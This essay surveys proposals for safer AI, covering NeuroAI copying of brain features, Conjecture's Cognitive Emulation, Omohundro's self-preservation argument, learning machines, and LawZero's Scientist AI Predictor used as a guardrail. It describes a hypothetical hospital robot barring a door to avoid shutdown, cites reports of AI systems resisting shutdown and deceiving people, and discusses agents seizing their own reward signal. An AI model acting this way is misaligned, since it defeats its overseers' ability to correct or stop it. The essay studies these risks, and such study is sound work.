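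### Choosing what to copy

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) agree that a complete copy of the brain would include its flaws. People wage war, favour those close to them and fall for manipulation. Even an exemplary person might be a poor template, because a copy could develop differently in new circumstances, as identical twins do. They therefore recommend copying only selected features, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

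It evaluates eight ways in which neuroscience could make AI safer. One is to build detailed models of the brain's sensory systems, find out what protects them from a kind of error that image-recognition networks make, and build that protection into AI. These networks can mistake one object for another when a picture is changed too slightly for a person to notice. Another proposal is to infer the brain's reward functions, partly by working out what people and animals must be seeking from what they do. If this succeeded, designers could supply the social drives that Byrnes fears they will leave out.

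Mineault and colleagues describe many of these proposals as embryonic, with much of the work still in white papers and blog posts. They do cite existing brain-inspired defences against altered images, and methods from neuroscience for examining artificial networks. But researchers can use those methods on any network, even one that does not resemble a brain, so the methods offer little support for building machines on the human pattern.

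Selective copying also requires knowing which features matter. A detailed simulation of a human brain is many years away and would use computing power very inefficiently. A designer who copies only the brain's general methods could leave out a detail that good behaviour depends on, and Mineault and colleagues admit that such details are hard to predict. They recommend studying the brain at several levels at once, which reduces the risk of a harmful omission but does not remove it.

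### Cognitive emulation

The AI company Conjecture wants to copy human reasoning, not the brain's wiring. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a program might notice an undefended knight and look for a way to attack it, and an observer could follow each step. It could run on any software, provided nothing else happened unnoticed in the background. Conjecture calls computation "Magic" when nobody understands why it works. Builders would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it.

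Conjecture hopes that following the human pattern would let builders predict what a system can do and keep its abilities within the human range. Laws and other institutions already cope reasonably well with beings of about human ability. One test is whether an organisation could replace any of its people with an emulation without a drastic change in how it works.

The proposal also assumes that builders can largely leave out emotions, values and desires. This is hard to reconcile with the aim of making systems as safe as people, and for the same reasons. An accountant may avoid fraud because of guilt, loyalty or fear of prison, but an emulation without emotions would have none of these motives. Conjecture itself notes that laws rely on people being constrained by emotion and self-preservation. Without those constraints, safety would depend on the system having limited abilities and a careful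 user.

Limits on ability may not be enough either. Conjecture also posted *Cognitive Emulation* on the online forum LessWrong, where one reader pointed out that emulations could run at high speed and in many copies. A thousand copies, each 50 times as fast as a person, would do 50,000 years of human work in a year. Other readers objected that human minds are hard to interpret, and that the post expressed a wish rather than a research plan. A reader with a background in neuroscience answered that an emulation would be easier to control than a person, because researchers could read and edit its connections, restore it to an earlier state and test it thousands of times.

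Conjecture concedes that its route to general intelligence is slower. It compares the choice to one between Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, and AlphaZero, a later, stronger program that was in some ways simpler because it needed much less hand-built knowledge. If Sutton's bitter lesson holds, competitors who accept more Magic will get ahead, so the plan needs either very patient builders or rules that restrain everyone.

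Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* later described the idea as building AI from components, with sparing use of language models, to automate real workflows. Longterm Wiki lists a company roadmap from December 2024 that uses the term "Cognitive Software". The original post withheld most technical details because other companies were racing to build powerful systems. Outsiders therefore had an argument for bounded systems but no way to check whether the bounds would hold.

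### A reason to stay switched on

Enactive researchers call for machines with a stake in their own survival, but such a machine might resist being switched off. Leaving survival out of the design may not solve the problem, according to an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-preservation helps an agent achieve almost any other goal, so a capable agent will tend to pursue it as a means. The same applies to gaining knowledge and control of its surroundings.

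Suppose a hospital robot has 20 meals to deliver and gets a utility of 1 for each. It learns that a technician will switch it off after the fifth. Barring the door would take as long as two deliveries but would let the robot complete the other 18. An ideal rational agent would bar the door because 18 deliveries have more utility than five, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

The robot's reason to bar the door depends on its circumstances. If another robot would deliver the remaining 15 meals, and the first robot values every delivery equally whoever makes it, barring the door would only mean two fewer meals delivered. Its reason to stay on disappears once it has delivered the last meal. A machine built to preserve itself would still have a reason to resist shutdown in both cases. A designer can therefore try to arrange an ordinary agent's goals so that it loses nothing by being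 shut down, but doing this for a self-maintaining machine would remove the stake in its own survival that enactive researchers want it to have.

A machine can have bodily needs without having such a stake. A homeostatic agent earns rewards by getting closer to its ideal state, so an agent already in that state has nothing more to gain. If shutdown ends the calculation, that agent has no reason to resist. If the designer instead treats being off as having no energy, shutdown brings a large penalty. This second design is closer to an organism but also more dangerous, because the agent will try to prevent shutdown.

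There is some evidence that machines without bodies can also resist shutdown. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which existing AI systems resisted shutdown, deceived people or acted to preserve themselves. Omohundro's argument may explain this behaviour, if a language model is working out that it needs to stay on to finish its task. But the model may instead be imitating people and fictional characters in its training text, in which case the danger comes from the human pattern itself.

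People might also build in self-preservation deliberately. Bengio and Cohen's group mention some who would welcome machines replacing humanity, and others who mean well and just want more humanlike companions.

### Four concerns about machines that learn like children

Dupoux and colleagues propose a machine that would learn from its own observations and actions throughout its life, and they raise four ethical concerns about it. One is that the more freely a machine learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its intended goals. A hospital could test a robot thoroughly in January, but by June the robot would have learned from thousands of patients and might behave differently. Dupoux and colleagues suggest auditing the machine and letting people intervene in System M, the part that controls what it learns from and when. Intervening there might not remove a harmful lesson already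 stored in the machine's other systems.

They call another danger "alignment hacking". Evolution selected animals for reproduction, but they also pursue things like play and exploration. The internal signals that usually guide them well can also lead to addiction, and a machine with similar signals could go wrong in a similar way. If it were rewarded for every large prediction error, for example, it might keep watching random static indefinitely, because static never becomes predictable. Other designs have this problem too. Bengio and Cohen's group cite a theoretical result that the best strategy for a reward-maximising agent is to seize control of its own reward signal, if it can, and then protect itself.

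A machine that behaves like a person may also win more trust than it deserves. Users may become attached to it, which gives the machine or its owner a chance to manipulate them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that people act on AI systems' suggestions and judge them much as they would judge a person's. This weakens Jilk's argument, because knowledge of people helps predict a machine only if the machine has similar drives, and users mostly see its manner. A language model can learn sympathetic phrases from text whether or not anything like sympathy affects its decisions. Dupoux and colleagues recommend openness about what such systems can and cannot do, and meaningful control by users and society.

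The last concern is for the machine itself, which might deserve moral consideration if some of its internal signals work as pain or fear do in animals. Dupoux and colleagues leave that question unresolved. The possibility complicates the case for humanlike machines, because some of the controls that would make them safer would be wrong to use on a person. For example, restoring an emulation to an earlier state and putting it through thousands of tests, as the LessWrong reader suggested, might be cruel if it could suffer.

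### A scientist without goals

Bengio and Cohen's group argue that AI researchers have copied both intelligence and agency from humans, and that a very intelligent machine is dangerous only if it has agency. They propose a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. It would form Bayesian beliefs as an ideal rational agent does, but it would output only probabilities and explanations instead of choosing actions.

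Scientist AI is named after an idealised scientist. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a replica of a real scientist would come with allegiances, biases and an agency that nobody could control. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, launched the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system. LawZero then had 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025).

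The central part of the system, called the Predictor, estimates the probability that a given statement is true. Before training, another program would sort the data into established facts and records of what people have said. If someone writes online that the Moon landings were faked, a language model learns to produce similar sentences. The Predictor would learn only that the person wrote this on a certain date, and would treat the claim itself as an open question. It would likewise treat a story in which a robot begs not to be switched off as evidence about the story's author rather than a pattern to imitate.

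Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make it true. A system that learned from the results of its published forecasts could come to favour forecasts that help make themselves true. The Predictor would therefore learn from a fixed set of data, and its developers would not be allowed to choose between versions based on how accurate each version's predictions proved after release.

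The Predictor could also act as a guardrail for itself or for other AI systems. Before releasing an answer or allowing an action, ordinary software would use the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would increase the risk of harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system gives no answer.

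Bengio and Richardson's group try to prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. In simplified notation, their result is

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when all the Predictors that might exist before training are grouped by their score on the training objective. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If causing a disaster required a Predictor to understate the risk in its answers to 30 separate questions, and each answer had an independent 50% chance of being too low, R would be 1/2^30, about one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most about one in a million.

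A real network's answers are not independent, though. A single mistaken belief that a gas is harmless could make all 30 too low. The paper's case that R and C would be small rests on arguments about how training should behave, not on measurements of a working system. The paper also specifies what the program that sorts the data must achieve but gives no finished method. Jilk's group doubted that anyone could prove much about a generally intelligent machine. This proof only partly answers that doubt, because it depends on assumptions nobody has yet confirmed.

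The design would not prevent people from building agents. Bengio acknowledged to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the world is demanding agents with goals, and said that a Predictor could help monitor them better in the short term. Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what a person with a certain goal would do next and acting on its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection, combined with independent checks and operational controls.

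### Does the large-world objection apply to Scientist AI?

A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever testing its beliefs. It is much less of a threat to Scientist AI, because a system that only predicts doesn't choose its own observations. Part of the problem returns if Scientist AI works as a guardrail. If it wrongly blocks a drug trial as too dangerous, nobody will collect the data that could correct the mistake.

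The problem of missing hypotheses remains. Bengio and colleagues place no limit on the length of a theory, so in principle the system could consider any theory it can express. But a neural network has to generate the theories, and it may miss the right one. They compare this to a visually impaired person searching for mountains with only an altimeter, who can never be sure of having found them all. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this can't help with a hazard that nobody has imagined. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tested the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields.

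Suppose a manufacturer asks whether it may sell a new refrigerant. Two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a 0.1% chance of serious harm and the other 20%. A Bayesian system averages them to get about 10%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the sale. A system that settled on the first theory would have allowed it. This advantage of the Bayesian approach disappears if no one has thought of the second theory, because the estimate is then 0.1% and the guardrail allows the sale.

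Something like this happened with chlorofluorocarbons. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants around 1930 because they were neither flammable nor very toxic, and chemists first proposed in 1974 that these compounds could destroy the ozone layer. A guardrail that applied every theory of fire and poisoning known in 1930 could still have approved them.

The proof does not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues state that it guarantees safety relative to the probabilities that the data and prior support, which may differ from the truth. More computing power would bring the Predictor closer to those probabilities, but it could not supply missing evidence.

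The large-world objection therefore applies to Scientist AI, but it is no particular reason to prefer a humanlike machine, since human scientists missed the danger to the ozone layer for more than 40 years. A more useful precaution is to introduce new things gradually and watch for effects that no theory predicts. This works best when harm appears quickly and nearby. A small trial of the new refrigerants would not have revealed the damage, because it became measurable only after decades of worldwide use.
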